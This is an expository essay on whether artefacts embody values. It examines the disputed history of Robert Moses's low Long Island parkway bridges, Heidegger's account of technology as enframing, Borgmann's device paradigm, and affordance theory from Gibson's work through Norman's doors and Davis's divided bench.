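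Winner fears that the discipline nuclear power requires would spread beyond the plants to the rest of society. When he was writing, some people proposed to replace dwindling uranium with plutonium, which reactors produce as a by-product. To stop terrorists or criminals from stealing it, a government might subject nuclear workers and ordinary citizens to background checks, informers and wiretapping, and in an emergency to martial law. Russell Ayres, who studied the legal consequences of recycling plutonium, predicted that after a theft the case for "literally turning the country upside down" would be overwhelming.

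Winner concedes that none of this is absolutely necessary, but he expects that once the plants exist, arguments from practical necessity will tend to defeat arguments from liberty. That seems plausible, but the danger he describes depends on a decision to recycle plutonium, so nuclear power may be more flexible than he allows. Critics of Engels could also cite Swedish car-assembly teams and worker-managed factories in Yugoslavia as signs that industry needs less hierarchy than managers suppose, a question Winner leaves open. The bomb is a stronger example, since no redesign would make it safe to leave in anyone's hands. None of these arguments relies on a designer's motives, so they wouldn't be weakened if the story about Moses were false.

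### Joerges's objections

In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the German sociologist Bernward Joerges traces the claim about Moses's intention to two of Caro's interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled driving along a parkway, noticing how low a bridge was and buying a yardstick to measure the next one. It was eleven feet high at the kerb, and Koppelman said he knew at once what Moses had done.

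Shapiro could report an order, whereas Koppelman inferred one from the height of the bridges. That inference is sound only if such heights were unusual for this kind of road, and Joerges argues that they were not. American parkways generally excluded lorries, buses and other commercial vehicles, a practice that began with nineteenth-century park roads for light carriages. Joerges knows of one exception at the time, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, where the bus lobby won after a long argument. Engineers who wrote to him added that raising the bridges would have been very expensive, and that Long Island had good transport without higher bridges.

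Joerges also argues that people could reach the beaches without the parkways. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways. The bridges did not separate rich passengers from poor ones either. They would stop a luxury coach but not a cheap second-hand car, which some working-class families had by the 1920s. Joerges calls Moses a "structural racist", like most of the East Coast establishment, but says that he never pursued explicitly racist schemes.

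Buses could reach the beach by other routes, so the popular story that the bridges sealed it off is false. This is a weaker objection to Caro, who claimed only that buses had to take local roads, which made the journey "discouragingly long and arduous". A much longer journey may rule out a trip for a family with one free day. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* quotes the passage, in which Caro adds that black groups found it very difficult to get the permits that buses needed to enter state parks.

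The rule against buses is a bigger problem, because if it already kept them off the parkways, the low bridges made little difference at the time. But Moses could still have had the motive that Caro reports. A later official could easily repeal the rule, whereas raising two hundred bridges would be enormously expensive, so a planner who wanted to keep buses out for good had a reason to use both. Saving money on height was an equally good reason to build low bridges for a planner who took the rule for granted. The rule therefore makes an innocent explanation possible but does not show that it is correct.

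### Woolgar and Cooper on how people use the story

Joerges compares the spread of the story to Chinese whispers, the children's game in which a message changes as each player passes it on. In one German retelling, Moses had become an architect and the parkways the only roads to the beach.

Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied in the same issue of the journal with *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (1999), which printed a bus timetable. According to a message on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, they had considered publishing the timetable alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". But they did not want to replace one settled history with another. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, quotes passages from their reply in which they call the story of the bridges a form of urban legend that nobody can bring to a conclusion, and warn against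 supposing that anyone has established Moses's true intentions.

Woolgar and Cooper are more interested in what people use the story for. They suggest that Winner's account of the bridges is itself an artefact, which he built to block the argument that a technology's effects are open to interpretation. Woolgar had already complained in 1991 that Winner treated a contestable effect as a definite one. Joerges answered that his own version was not definitive either, and that he mainly wanted teachers to handle such parables with care.

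Joerges also predicted that people would cite the story less often, but *The Moral Use of Technology* (2007) still tells it as fact. It again calls Moses an architect, and it changes the excluded visitors to "predominantly black locals".

According to another message on the SIGCIS list, some readers thought the reply abandoned the researcher's duty to resolve the question or keep quiet, while others valued it as a reminder that conclusive evidence is rare. Both reactions seem partly justified. Writers do choose the version of the story that suits their theory, and its popularity is no evidence that it is true. But whether a bus fits under a bridge is a matter of fact. NYC Urbanism mentions a bus full of high-school students that crashed into a low bridge on Moses's Southern State Parkway. Researchers can also find out whether his bridges were lower than other people's.

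### The measured clearances

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, had long doubted the story, though he did not doubt that Moses was a bigot. In 2017 he recorded the clearances of 20 bridges, viaducts and overpasses on other parkways of the period and compared them with those of the 20 original ones on the Southern State Parkway, according to History News Network's *Fact Check*, which reproduces parts of a Washington Post article. The Southern State clearances were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism gives their average as 107.6 inches eastbound, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had been right.

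Campanella's measurements count against Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing different from other parks commissioners, at least on height. Campanella agrees with Joerges that excluding buses was normal on early parkways and had nothing to do with race. He also notes that the Southern State bridges copied earlier ones in Westchester County, north of the city, which were already low. This makes it harder to explain by custom why the Southern State bridges were lower still.

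Kenneth Jackson, a historian at Columbia University, still rejects the story. In an email that History News Network reproduces, he cites Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, who attributed their height to cost. Cost could explain why the Long Island bridges were lower than Westchester's if money was tighter on Long Island, but someone would need to check the budgets to show this. The alleged motive doesn't fully explain the difference either. If buses were twelve feet tall, as Winner has it, a ten-foot bridge would have stopped them just as a nine-foot one did.

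The parkway bridges were unusually low, though buses were barred from the parkways anyway and people could reach the beach by other routes. The case for a racist intention rests mainly on Shapiro's account, given decades later, and Campanella's measurements make that account more credible. Such an intention is plausible and perhaps more likely than not, but it isn't proven.

### Intention, effect and embodied value

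What Moses wanted, what his bridges did and what value they embody are separate matters. Van de Poel and Kroes set two conditions for a thing to embody a value. People must have designed it for that value, and the design must be able to work. These conditions apply equally to a bad aim such as exclusion. The table shows what follows from four possible histories of the bridges.

| Possible history | Intention to exclude | Effect on access | Bridges embody exclusion |
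|---|---|---|---|
| Moses wanted to exclude bus passengers, and the bridges kept some away | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He wanted to exclude them, but the rule against buses had already done so | Yes | Little or none | Yes |
| He wanted to save money, but the bridges kept some bus passengers away | No | Yes | No |
| He wanted to save money, and the bridges kept nobody away | No | None | No |

In the second history, the bridges could stop a bus if anyone repealed the rule, so they resemble a sea dike that no storm has tested. The third history is the most contentious. Heyndels allows that an artefact may go against the value of fairness if it contributes to social inequality, even if nobody intended this. One of his examples is a 2009 controversy over an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. On this view, low bridges that Moses built only to save money could still be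 value-laden, as could the buildings that shut out disabled people. But this view makes it harder to say how embodying a bad value differs from having a bad effect.

A committed neutralist would not accept the bridges as a counterexample even if Caro's account were correct. Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, argue that artefacts such as bridges can never be moral agents or parts of them, and conclude that they are neutral tools. Someone who holds this view can say that Moses was a racist who found an effective tool. Proving Caro right would establish Moses's motive and perhaps the bridges' effect, but it would take a separate philosophical argument to show that the value belongs to the bridges.

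### What a possible or disputed example can prove

Heyndels mentions the historical dispute in a footnote and says that, strictly speaking, it does not matter to the strong neutrality thesis. He reads that thesis as a claim about necessity, so a merely possible counterexample would refute it, provided that the value really belonged to the bridge. A real example would be more persuasive, but it is not needed.

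The dispute matters more to anyone who thinks that people can identify values by examining artefacts. Koppelman believed he had done this by measuring the bridges with a yardstick, which is close to what Pitt demanded when he asked his opponents to point to the value on a blueprint. But his measurements would have been the same if Moses had only been saving money. Heyndels treats the controversy as normal empirical research into a designer's intentions, and he is right that historians can investigate them. Nearly all their evidence, however, comes from outside the bridges, from interviews, traffic rules and measurements of other parkways. Without such evidence, people may be unable to tell whether a structure embodies a value, however carefully they measure it.

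## Heidegger's power station on the Rhine

The argument over Moses's bridges depends on what one planner wanted and what his structures did. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) rejected the neutral view of technology for reasons unrelated to anyone's motives. *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) argues that people misunderstand technology if they think of it simply as a collection of tools. In his view, the worst mistake is to regard it as neutral, because this makes people "utterly blind" to what technology is.

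Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric power station on the Rhine, which he compares with an old wooden bridge. He discusses a silver chalice and several Greek words before introducing this example. His prose is notoriously hard, but the steps of the argument are fairly clear.

### A correct definition

Heidegger starts with two common definitions of technology, as a means to an end and as a human activity. He treats them as one, because choosing ends and making the means to them is a human activity. He accepts that this definition is correct and that it covers radar stations and jet aircraft as well as weather vanes.

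But a definition can be correct without reaching the essence of a thing. What makes every tree a tree is not itself a tree that someone could find in the wood. In the same way, Heidegger says, the essence of technology is not itself technological, so a person could inspect every machine in the world without finding it.

The usual definition of technology as a means also encourages people to think they need only handle it properly, so the more it seems to slip out of their control, the more urgently they want to master it. Heidegger asks what happens to this wish for mastery if technology is not merely a means.

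### The silver chalice

A means is something that brings about an effect, so Heidegger turns next to causes. Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished four kinds. For a silver chalice, they are the silver, the shape of a chalice, the religious rite it is for, and the silversmith. Modern readers tend to count only the silversmith as a cause, because they think of causes as producing results. Heidegger claims that the Greeks thought the chalice was indebted to all four. The silversmith's part is to consider the other three carefully and bring them together.

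Together, the four bring something into view that was not there before. Heidegger calls this bringing-forth (*poiesis*) and says that it also happens when a blossom opens, though a blossom needs no craftsman. Bringing-forth is a kind of revealing, his word for the way things come to show themselves as what they are. He finds support in the Greek word *techne*, from which "technology" comes. He says that the Greeks used it together with their word for knowledge until Plato's time, and that it referred less to making things than to understanding something thoroughly. A shipbuilder, for example, has to picture the finished ship in advance and choose the timber accordingly.

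Heidegger concludes that technology is a way of revealing. Someone who thinks technology is neutral could accept nearly all of this, because seeing a lump of silver as a possible chalice is a skill, and people can use skills for good or bad ends. Heidegger also concedes that his account might seem to fit Greek craftsmen but not modern machinery. His case against neutrality therefore depends on whether modern technology reveals things in a distinctive and troubling way.

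### The river and the bridge

Heidegger thinks that people who use modern technology demand that nature supply energy they can extract and store. He calls this "challenging". He contrasts it with an old windmill, whose sails turn only when the wind blows and which stores no energy, and with a peasant who sows grain and watches over its growth. In a coal-mining district, however, miners stockpile coal so that it is ready to give heat, which makes the steam that keeps a factory running.

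The power station belongs to a similar sequence, in which the pressure of the Rhine turns turbines, the turbines drive machines that generate current, and a network of cables distributes it. The old wooden bridge stood in the river and joined its banks for hundreds of years. Heidegger says the power station reverses this relation, because the river has become part of the plant. The river is now a supplier of water power because of what the power station is.

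Heidegger anticipates the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape. Perhaps it is, he replies, but only as a sight on call for tour groups sent there by the holiday industry. To show how much has changed, he compares the Rhine in the power station with the Rhine in Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn "The Rhine". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) interprets the bridge as an invitation to contemplate the river's beauty. Heidegger says less than this about the bridge, and uses the poem to suggest another way of seeing the water.

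Heidegger's contrast between old and new machines is weaker than he makes it sound. For centuries, millers stored water in ponds so that they could grind when they chose, while power stations on the Rhine mostly use the flow as it comes. So storage alone cannot distinguish modern technology from older crafts. Heidegger has a better case if he means the whole network, in which people count on power at any moment and arrange rivers, mines and factories to supply it.

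### Standing-reserve and enframing

Heidegger calls whatever people treat in this way *Bestand*, which his English translator translates as "standing-reserve". It means stock kept on call for further use. According to Heidegger, an airliner on a runway stands there only to guarantee transport, and every part of it has to be ready for take-off, though we can also describe it as an ordinary object. He adds that such a machine is "completely unautonomous", since it has its place only through the system that orders it. He therefore gives no support to the idea that machines have goals of their own.

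People also come to count as stock. Heidegger cites the phrases "human resources" and a clinic's "supply of patients". He also describes a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works, whether he knows it or not, for an industry that needs cellulose for paper. The paper goes to newspapers and magazines, which supply the public with ready-made opinions. Yet Heidegger holds that people never become merely stock, because they also take part in ordering things as stock.

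Heidegger calls this way of understanding everything as a resource *Gestell*, or enframing. In ordinary German a *Gestell* is a frame or rack, such as a bookrack, and Heidegger admits that his use of the word is strange. He insists that enframing is not a kind of machine, so a steam turbine, a radio transmitter and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) are not examples of it. People take part in enframing, but nobody decided on it, and they find themselves already within it.

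Heidegger's view of the power station is part of a larger theory of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, he held that the West has passed through four or five epochs, from the Greek to the technological, each with its own understanding of what it means for something to exist. In the present epoch, he thought, to exist is to be a resource that people can order.

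### Danger and saving power

This theory explains why Heidegger is hostile to the neutral view. People who think technology is neutral conclude that they should take control of it and direct it to good ends. But on Heidegger's account, enframing consists in taking control of things and directing them, so their response is itself a form of enframing. A conscientious regulator may still see the Rhine as a supply to manage, just as a careless factory owner does.

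Heidegger denies that technology is demonic and regards cursing it as helpless rebellion. He is less afraid of lethal machines than of people who treat everything as stock and end up having to count themselves as stock, just when they think of themselves as lords of the earth. He also fears that enframing will drive out every other way of revealing and hide the fact that it is only one of them. Someone who has only ever thought of a river as a supply of power is unlikely to notice that there are other ways of seeing it.

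Hölderlin wrote that where danger is, "the saving power" also grows. Heidegger takes this to mean that the remedy has to come from understanding enframing. Enframing is a way in which things appear, and they need people to appear to. Anyone who realises this has recognised a human role that the idea of human resources leaves out. Heidegger then looks to art, which the Greeks also called *techne*, as a possible source of another way of revealing, though he says nobody can tell whether it will provide one. The philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg, in *The Question Concerning Technê*, calls these reflections doubtful, and they are brief. Heidegger claims only that reflection can prepare for something that might remove the danger, not that human action can remove it.

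### The hammer in *Being and Time*

Heidegger had written about much simpler equipment in *Being and Time* (1927), where he argues that, strictly speaking, no tool exists by itself. A pen belongs with ink, paper, a blotting pad, a table and a lamp, and people understand the whole room as a place to live and work before they pick out any single thing in it. He calls equipment's way of being "readiness-to-hand". A carpenter understands a hammer best by hammering with it, and someone who only looks at it, however closely, will not discover its readiness-to-hand.

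A tool in use also tends to go unnoticed, because the carpenter attends to the work and not to the hammer. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger traces the chain of purposes the hammer belongs to. The hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening something, fastening is for protection against bad weather, and the protection is for the sake of sheltering someone. The chain ends with a person (Heidegger's term is *Dasein*) whose own way of living matters to him or her. On this analysis, the hammer's purpose comes from human life and not from any aim of its own.

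People notice the web of purposes when something goes wrong. *Being and Time* describes three ways this happens: a tool may be unusable, it may be missing, or something else may be in the way. A carpenter whose hammer breaks notices what it was for and, with that, as *Being and Time* puts it, the whole "workshop" in which he has been at home all along.

In the later essay, people overlook something different, which a breakdown would probably not reveal. When a power station fails, engineers restore the supply, and nobody needs to ask whether a river is more than a supply. In the earlier text, the carpenter's chain of purposes ends in somebody's shelter. In the later account, people unlock, transform, store, distribute and redirect energy without end, and the forester is one more link in the chain. The earlier text also describes everyday dealings with equipment in general, whereas enframing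 belongs to one historical epoch.

The two texts are closer in what they say about nature. In 1927 Heidegger had already written that the wood is a forest of timber, the mountain a quarry of rock, and that "the river is water-power". Zimmerman reports in *Ontologia instrumentalista* that the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus placed the early book in an ambiguous middle ground. Dreyfus held that its instrumentalism was not yet fully technological, because the book describes a craftsman's shop and does not treat nature as undifferentiated stock. That seems right, since a miller who sees the river as water power can still admire it at other times, whereas on Heidegger's later account even that admiration has become something for the holiday industry to supply.

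Heidegger would probably have rejected both sides of the dispute about whether guns or dikes embody values. In *Being and Time* he objects to describing equipment as mere things "invested with value", because this assumes that we first meet bare objects and then add something to them, and because nobody has explained what this adding consists of. He therefore rejects neutrality without claiming that artefacts are value-laden.

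### Devices or an understanding of being

Graham Harman's *Technology, Objects and Things in Heidegger* (2010) argues that what Heidegger says about tools applies to trees and monkeys as much as to hammers, and so rejects the common reading on which he thinks hammers and wooden bridges are good and power stations bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise explains that, for Heidegger, the spread of devices is superficial and conceals a change in how people understand being. Heidegger's own text supports this, since he says that technological activity responds to enframing but never brings it about.

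If this reading is correct, Heidegger's examples prove less than they seem to. A landowner could see an old windmill only as a source of income, while a hydraulic engineer could love the Rhine. The difference would lie in their understanding, and we could not discover it by examining the machines. If the machines do make the difference, Heidegger needs to say which of their features are responsible, and storing energy is not a satisfactory answer. He might say that the power station is good evidence of the modern understanding because hardly anyone would have built it without that understanding. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether people who use the station's electricity have to share the understanding.

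It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Heidegger notes that mathematical physics arose almost two centuries before modern machine technology, which would ordinarily suggest that the technology grew out of the science. He replies that the essence of technology was already at work in the physics, though hidden. A theory that can explain this order of events could probably explain the opposite order too. The American philosopher Richard Rorty complained that Heidegger's history of being is vacuous because he does not check it against ordinary history. Mark Okrent answers that the history of being is correlated with ordinary history but is not simply a function of it. But a correlation can be checked, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy admits that Heidegger gives few indications of the connection.

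### Whether the account is too general

Feenberg, Verbeek and the American philosopher Don Ihde object that Heidegger generalises too much. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) describes this criticism as part of an "empirical turn", in which philosophers stopped theorising about technology in general and began to study particular technologies in use. Verbeek argues that Heidegger's approach reduces artefacts to the conditions that make them possible and so overlooks what they do. Verbeek's theory of mediation is partly an attempt to correct this.

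The objection is strong. Heidegger writes that people can release atomic energy "either for destruction or for peaceful use", and enframing covers both, just as it covers both a dam that drowns a village and one with a passage for fish. The concept doesn't help someone choose between the two dams. Heidegger could answer that he never set out to help with such choices. That is a fair defence of the essay, but people who have to make those choices still need to study dams.

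Feenberg adds that Heidegger's account leaves no room for redesign. He cites Minitel, a network of terminals that the French telephone authority gave to households in the 1980s, mainly for looking up information. Users turned it into a way of talking to one another, and it became a different technology from the one its planners intended. Feenberg and Dana Belu also argue that Heidegger treats modern technology as totally binding yet allows exceptions, which makes it an "incurable disease with a cure".

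Ihde accused Heidegger of nostalgia in the essay "Deromanticizing Heidegger", and Heidegger's examples do suggest it. He writes tenderly about peasants, chalices and old bridges, and hardly mentions how hard peasants worked or how often their harvests failed. But he denies wanting to revive the past, calling the wish absurd, and in a 1955 address he recommended using technical devices while remaining inwardly free of them. The charge of nostalgia is a fair criticism of his examples, but it does not refute his theory.

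Dreyfus defended Heidegger along these lines, arguing that Heidegger was worried about an understanding of being and not about the harm that particular devices cause, so people can keep the devices while giving up the understanding. His example was Japan, where he thought a traditional outlook had survived alongside the most advanced electronics. If he was right about Japan, enframing can be overcome. The example also makes the theory easier to test, since anthropologists can study how people with modern appliances think about their surroundings. But it makes the power station seem less important, because building one would not commit anybody to enframing.

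Iain Thomson replied to Feenberg in 2000 and returned to the subject in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025). His reply distinguished three charges against Heidegger. Thomson rejected the first, that Heidegger gives technology a timeless essence, because enframing belongs to a particular epoch. He accepted in part the second, that Heidegger makes technology a force beyond human control, but thought this position defensible. The third was that Heidegger treats all devices alike. Thomson agreed that for Heidegger they share an essence, but argued that this does not oblige him to reject them all. This doesn't fully answer Feenberg, who also wanted a way to tell better machines from worse ones.

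### Farming and the death camps

The most serious objection concerns a sentence that Heidegger left out of the published essay. In one of the 1949 Bremen lectures that he developed into the essay, he said that mechanised agriculture was "in essence the same" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers and extermination camps, as the starving of countries by blockade, and as the making of hydrogen bombs. He kept only the remark that agriculture is now "the mechanized food industry".

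Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and remained a member until the regime ended. Scholars have documented his anti-Semitism and dispute how much it affected his philosophy. The French philosopher Philippe Lacoue-Labarthe, who owed much to him, accepted that mass extermination and technology were connected, but found the sentence scandalous because it does not mention that the victims were above all Jews.

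A defender can point out that "essence" has a technical meaning here. On this reading, Heidegger meant that the same way of understanding things made mechanised farming and the gas chambers possible, not that ploughing with a tractor is as bad as murder. He also said in another of the Bremen lectures that the camps had turned their victims into pieces of stock, so he may have seen something terrible in them. But if farming and the gas chambers are the same only in this technical sense, then the essence of technology leaves out the most important difference between a combine harvester and a gas chamber. We learn more about what was wrong with the death-camp furnaces from Miller's analysis than from enframing, because Miller examines the devices and what people built them for, and finds that the extra muffles had no decent justification.

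### Borgmann's stove

Albert Borgmann, a German-born philosopher who taught in Montana, tried to keep Heidegger's concern while saying more about actual things. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984) he compares a wood-burning stove with central heating. The stove gave a household a place to gather and divided the daily work of cutting wood, fetching it and lighting the fire among its members. Central heating supplies only warmth. Its machinery is out of sight, and the family doesn't need to know anything about it.

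Borgmann uses the term "device paradigm" for this separation of a commodity, such as warmth, from the activities that once went with it. A good device makes its commodity available instantly, everywhere, safely and easily. He contrasts devices with "focal things", such as a musical instrument or a carefully prepared family meal, which demand skill and attention and bring people together. He asks people only to make room for focal things and the practices that go with them, not to give up devices.

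This version partly answers the complaint about generality, because we can ask of any new appliance which activities it replaces and whether anyone will miss them. The answers will vary, since a family that buys a dishwasher may talk less at the sink or more at the table. The stove example is also somewhat nostalgic, since whoever had to get up first on a January morning might have been glad to have a radiator instead. But this is now a disagreement about how people ought to live, and we can discuss it with evidence about particular households.

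### The case for going back to the deeper level

Longo and Coeckelbergh think that the empirical turn went too far. They use Heidegger's distinction between "ontic" and "ontological" inquiry. Ontic inquiry describes particular things, their properties and their effects, such as the height of a bridge and who could pass under it. Ontological inquiry asks what makes it possible for things to have such effects and meanings. They argue that philosophers who study one artefact at a time have neglected ontological inquiry, partly because those philosophers read Winner's essay on the politics of artefacts in isolation from his other work.

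In a later paper, Winner borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase "forms of life" to describe technologies such as the telephone, which people pick up and put down like any tool but after a while can hardly imagine living without. Coeckelbergh developed this idea by listing four structures that are in place before people use a technology and that shape what they do with it: language, social relations, human bodies and material infrastructure. For example, how someone talks to an AI assistant may depend on a language that makes it easy to call the assistant "she" and on a society with settled ideas about women's work.

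Longo and Coeckelbergh also draw on Hannah Arendt, Heidegger's former student. She compared the shared world of made things to a table, which both relates and separates the people who sit around it. On this view, Moses's bridges stopped certain vehicles, but they were also a lasting part of the world New Yorkers shared, and they helped make segregation a normal way of life.

The argument is a useful reminder that a bridge has political effects only in a society with certain habits and divisions. It is less successful as a criticism of studying particular artefacts. A bridge that everyone can pass under also depends on language, bodies, social relations and infrastructure, so these conditions alone cannot explain what was wrong with Moses's bridges. Whether his bridges really helped to maintain segregation depends on buses, permits and alternative routes, about which historians disagree. Longo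 and Coeckelbergh would partly agree, since they want to study artefacts together with these broader conditions and accept that inquiry has to start from particular things.

Longo and Coeckelbergh's most original claim is that some technologies no longer resemble Arendt's table. A bridge is political in Winner's sense because it stays in place for decades. The algorithms that select posts on TikTok or Instagram keep adjusting to what each user does, so users share no stable object to examine and argue about together. They concede that platforms also have durable features, such as moderation policies, but think the constant adjustment matters more politically. They offer no measurements to support this ranking. Testing it would require studying how particular feeds change and how users respond.

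## Doors, stairs and benches as cases of affordance

An affordance is a possibility for action that an object offers to a user with a given body and abilities. Psychologists and designers use the concept to explain mistakes such as repeatedly pulling a door that has to be pushed. Heidegger's theory doesn't help explain these mistakes, because it treats every power station alike. Some philosophers think the concept of an affordance can also explain how an artefact embodies a value, whatever its designer intended.

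### Gibson's seat and postbox

In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), the American psychologist James Gibson explains that he made up the noun "affordance" to refer to the environment and the animal together, because no existing word did. A surface supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid. If it is also about knee-high, a person can sit on it. A physicist could measure these properties with ordinary instruments, but whether a surface is rigid enough or knee-high depends on the animal. A pond holds up a water bug but not a cow, and a comfortable seat for an adult may be an obstacle to a toddler.

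An affordance is therefore a relation, and it exists whether or not anyone notices it. The psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox attracts people only when they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that, although a person's interest in the postbox changes, it always affords posting letters to anyone who can write and lives in a community with a postal service.

*Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) puts the relation into symbols. An affordance φ is a set of triples,

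φ ⊆ *A* × *O* × *E*,

where *A*, *O* and *E* are sets of actors, objects and environments, each taken together with its properties. For climbing stairs, φ would contain a particular person, staircase and environment if that person could climb that staircase in that environment. The environment needs a place of its own because the same person might manage the same stairs when they are dry but not when they are icy. Gibson's postbox needs it too, since without a postal service it would only be a box with a slot.

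Gibson also claimed, more controversially, that people see affordances directly, without first seeing shapes and colours and then working out what the thing is good for. Like Heidegger, he complained that nobody had explained how people could add meaning to a bare object. But he accepted that perception can go wrong. When researchers laid a strong sheet of glass over a drop, many crawling babies patted the glass but would not go onto it, although it would have held them. Adults make the opposite mistake when they walk into a closed glass door.

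### Warren's stairs

In 1984 the psychologist William Warren tested the idea with three experiments on stairs. His participants were two groups of young men, one averaging about 1.64 metres tall and the other about 1.90. He compared the height of each step, called the riser, with the climber's leg length. According to *Climbability*, a page from the University of Oklahoma's health sciences centre, he calculated leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height.

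In one experiment, short and tall men looked at pictures of stairs and judged whether they could climb them without using their hands or knees. A mechanical model of the leg predicted that climbing this way would become impossible once the riser exceeded 88 per cent of leg length. The tall men accepted higher steps than the short men, but both groups set the limit at almost exactly this ratio.

Warren also measured how much energy the men used on a motorised staircase with adjustable steps. Low steps require many lifts of the leg and high steps require great effort for each one, so the least tiring height lies in between. For both groups it was about 26 per cent of leg length. In other trials, the men chose between pictures of stairs and preferred risers of about a quarter of their leg length, close to the measured optimum.

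The table applies Warren's ratios to two imaginary climbers.

| | Short climber | Tall climber |
|---|---|---|
| Leg length | 75 cm | 95 cm |
| Highest climbable riser (0.88 × leg length) | 66 cm | 84 cm |
| Least tiring riser (0.26 × leg length) | 20 cm | 25 cm |
| Ratio for a ledge 75 cm high | 1.00 | 0.79 |

A tall climber can step onto a ledge that a short climber has to scramble up using hands or knees. The ledge is the same height for both, so someone who measured only the ledge could not tell whether it affords stepping up.

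These results support Gibson's claim that affordances depend on the body, and they show that people can judge some affordances accurately by eye. They do not show that people perceive affordances directly. Someone might see how high a step is and unconsciously compare it with what they know about their legs. Researchers who later tested older adults found that they had to account for declining leg strength as well as leg length. This fits Gibson's theory but makes the figure of 88 per cent less general than it looks.

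Another problem is how to find the limit of an affordance. Franchak and Adolph (2014) point out that some researchers have used the smallest doorway a person can pass through, while others have used the highest barrier that makes people duck. A cautious person may duck under a barrier that would have missed their head by several centimetres, so a study of ducking partly measures caution. A study of what an object affords should measure what people can do, even if designers are often more interested in what people actually do.

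### Norman's doors

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the term "affordance" into design with the book now called *The Design of Everyday Things*. His best-known example is a door that people have to push but that has a vertical handle, which leads them to pull. Norman attributes the mistake to the design, though many people blame themselves.

*Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) explains why a door handle can mislead people. Gripping a vertical bar puts the hand and arm in a good position to pull, whereas a flat plate offers no grip and is easier to push. People need no instructions if the hardware fits the way the door opens; otherwise they make mistakes and the door needs a sign.

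Norman changed the concept of affordance by focusing on what users think they can do. For Gibson, a door that opens when people push it affords pushing even if everybody pulls. But an affordance that no one notices is of little use to a designer, so designers began to use "affordance" for the visible hint instead of the possibility itself. Norman came to regret this, and in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* (1999) he complained about people who said, "I put an affordance there." A circle drawn on a screen may show users where to click, but it doesn't make the screen any easier to click.

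Norman (2008) therefore recommended the word "signifier" for the hint. A signifier is any cue that people can perceive, whether or not anyone put it there deliberately. A flag shows which way the wind is blowing, and so does moving grass. A path that people have worn across a field is also a signifier, because newcomers can see where others have walked. The pull handle is a misleading signifier, and fixing the door means changing either the handle or the hinges.

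Psychologists as well as designers have changed Gibson's concept. *On the Evolution of a Radical Concept* traces its use by influential experimental psychologists and concludes that it now differs significantly from what he intended.

### Gaver's distinction

Before Norman introduced his new word, Gaver had already separated affordances from the information people have about them. This gives four combinations.

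| | Something suggests the action | Nothing suggests the action |
|---|---|---|
| The action is possible | Perceptible affordance: a flat plate on a door that opens with a push | Hidden affordance: falling into a pit under brushwood |
| The action is impossible | False affordance: opening a locked door by its pull handle | Correct rejection: walking through a brick wall |

Opening Norman's door by pulling is a false affordance, and opening it by pushing is a hidden one until someone adds a sign or leans on the door. The term "false affordance" is slightly unfortunate, because on Gibson's definition there is no affordance, only misleading information.

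Gaver also noticed that using one affordance may reveal another. A lever door handle looks graspable, but its appearance may not show that it turns. A person who grasps it and presses down slightly can feel it move, and once it has turned fully, their hand is well placed to pull. Gaver calls these sequential affordances. They help explain how people can learn to use an unfamiliar object without instructions, and why a designer need not make everything visible at the start.

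### Davis's scheme and the divided bench

The sociologist Jenny Davis thought it was too simple to ask only whether an artefact affords an action. In *Theorizing Affordances* (Cyborgology, 2015), she describes a student who asked how a wooden fence differs from a rope around a property. Both keep people out, but anyone can step over the rope. Davis proposed four terms for these differences in force: "request", "demand", "allow" and "encourage". Davis and Chouinard's *Theorizing Affordances* (2016) added "discourage" and "refuse".

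An online form can illustrate most of Davis's terms. An optional box for a photograph requests one, because the user can easily leave it empty. A compulsory box demands an answer, because the user cannot submit the form without filling it in. A large text box in the middle of the page encourages people to write, a tiny one discourages them, and a box that accepts only numbers refuses words. The form allows actions that it makes neither especially easy nor especially hard, such as leaving the page open during lunch.

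The same object may fall under different terms for different people. In Laddapong's (2021) interview, *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, Davis names three conditions on which this depends. *Perception* is what a person knows about an artefact's functions, *dexterity* is their ability to operate it, and *legitimacy* is how far culture and institutions support their use of it.

A park bench with armrests between the seats is a good example for the scheme. Some cities install such benches, and critics say the aim is to keep homeless people from sleeping on them. The table shows how the same armrests could affect different people.

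| Person | Effect in Davis's terms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker eating lunch | Allows sitting | One seat is wide enough |
| Older person with weak knees | Encourages sitting | The armrests help with standing up again |
| Very broad person | Discourages or refuses sitting | The armrests are too close together |
| Adult who wants to sleep | Refuses lying down | The armrests block the length of the bench |
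| Small child | Allows lying down | The child fits between two armrests |

Removing the armrests would not give everyone equal use of the bench. A park warden might wake a man in dirty clothes but let a jogger sleep. The bench would physically afford lying down to both, but only the jogger's nap would have the legitimacy that Davis describes. To let more people rest there, an official would have to change the warden's instructions as well as the bench.

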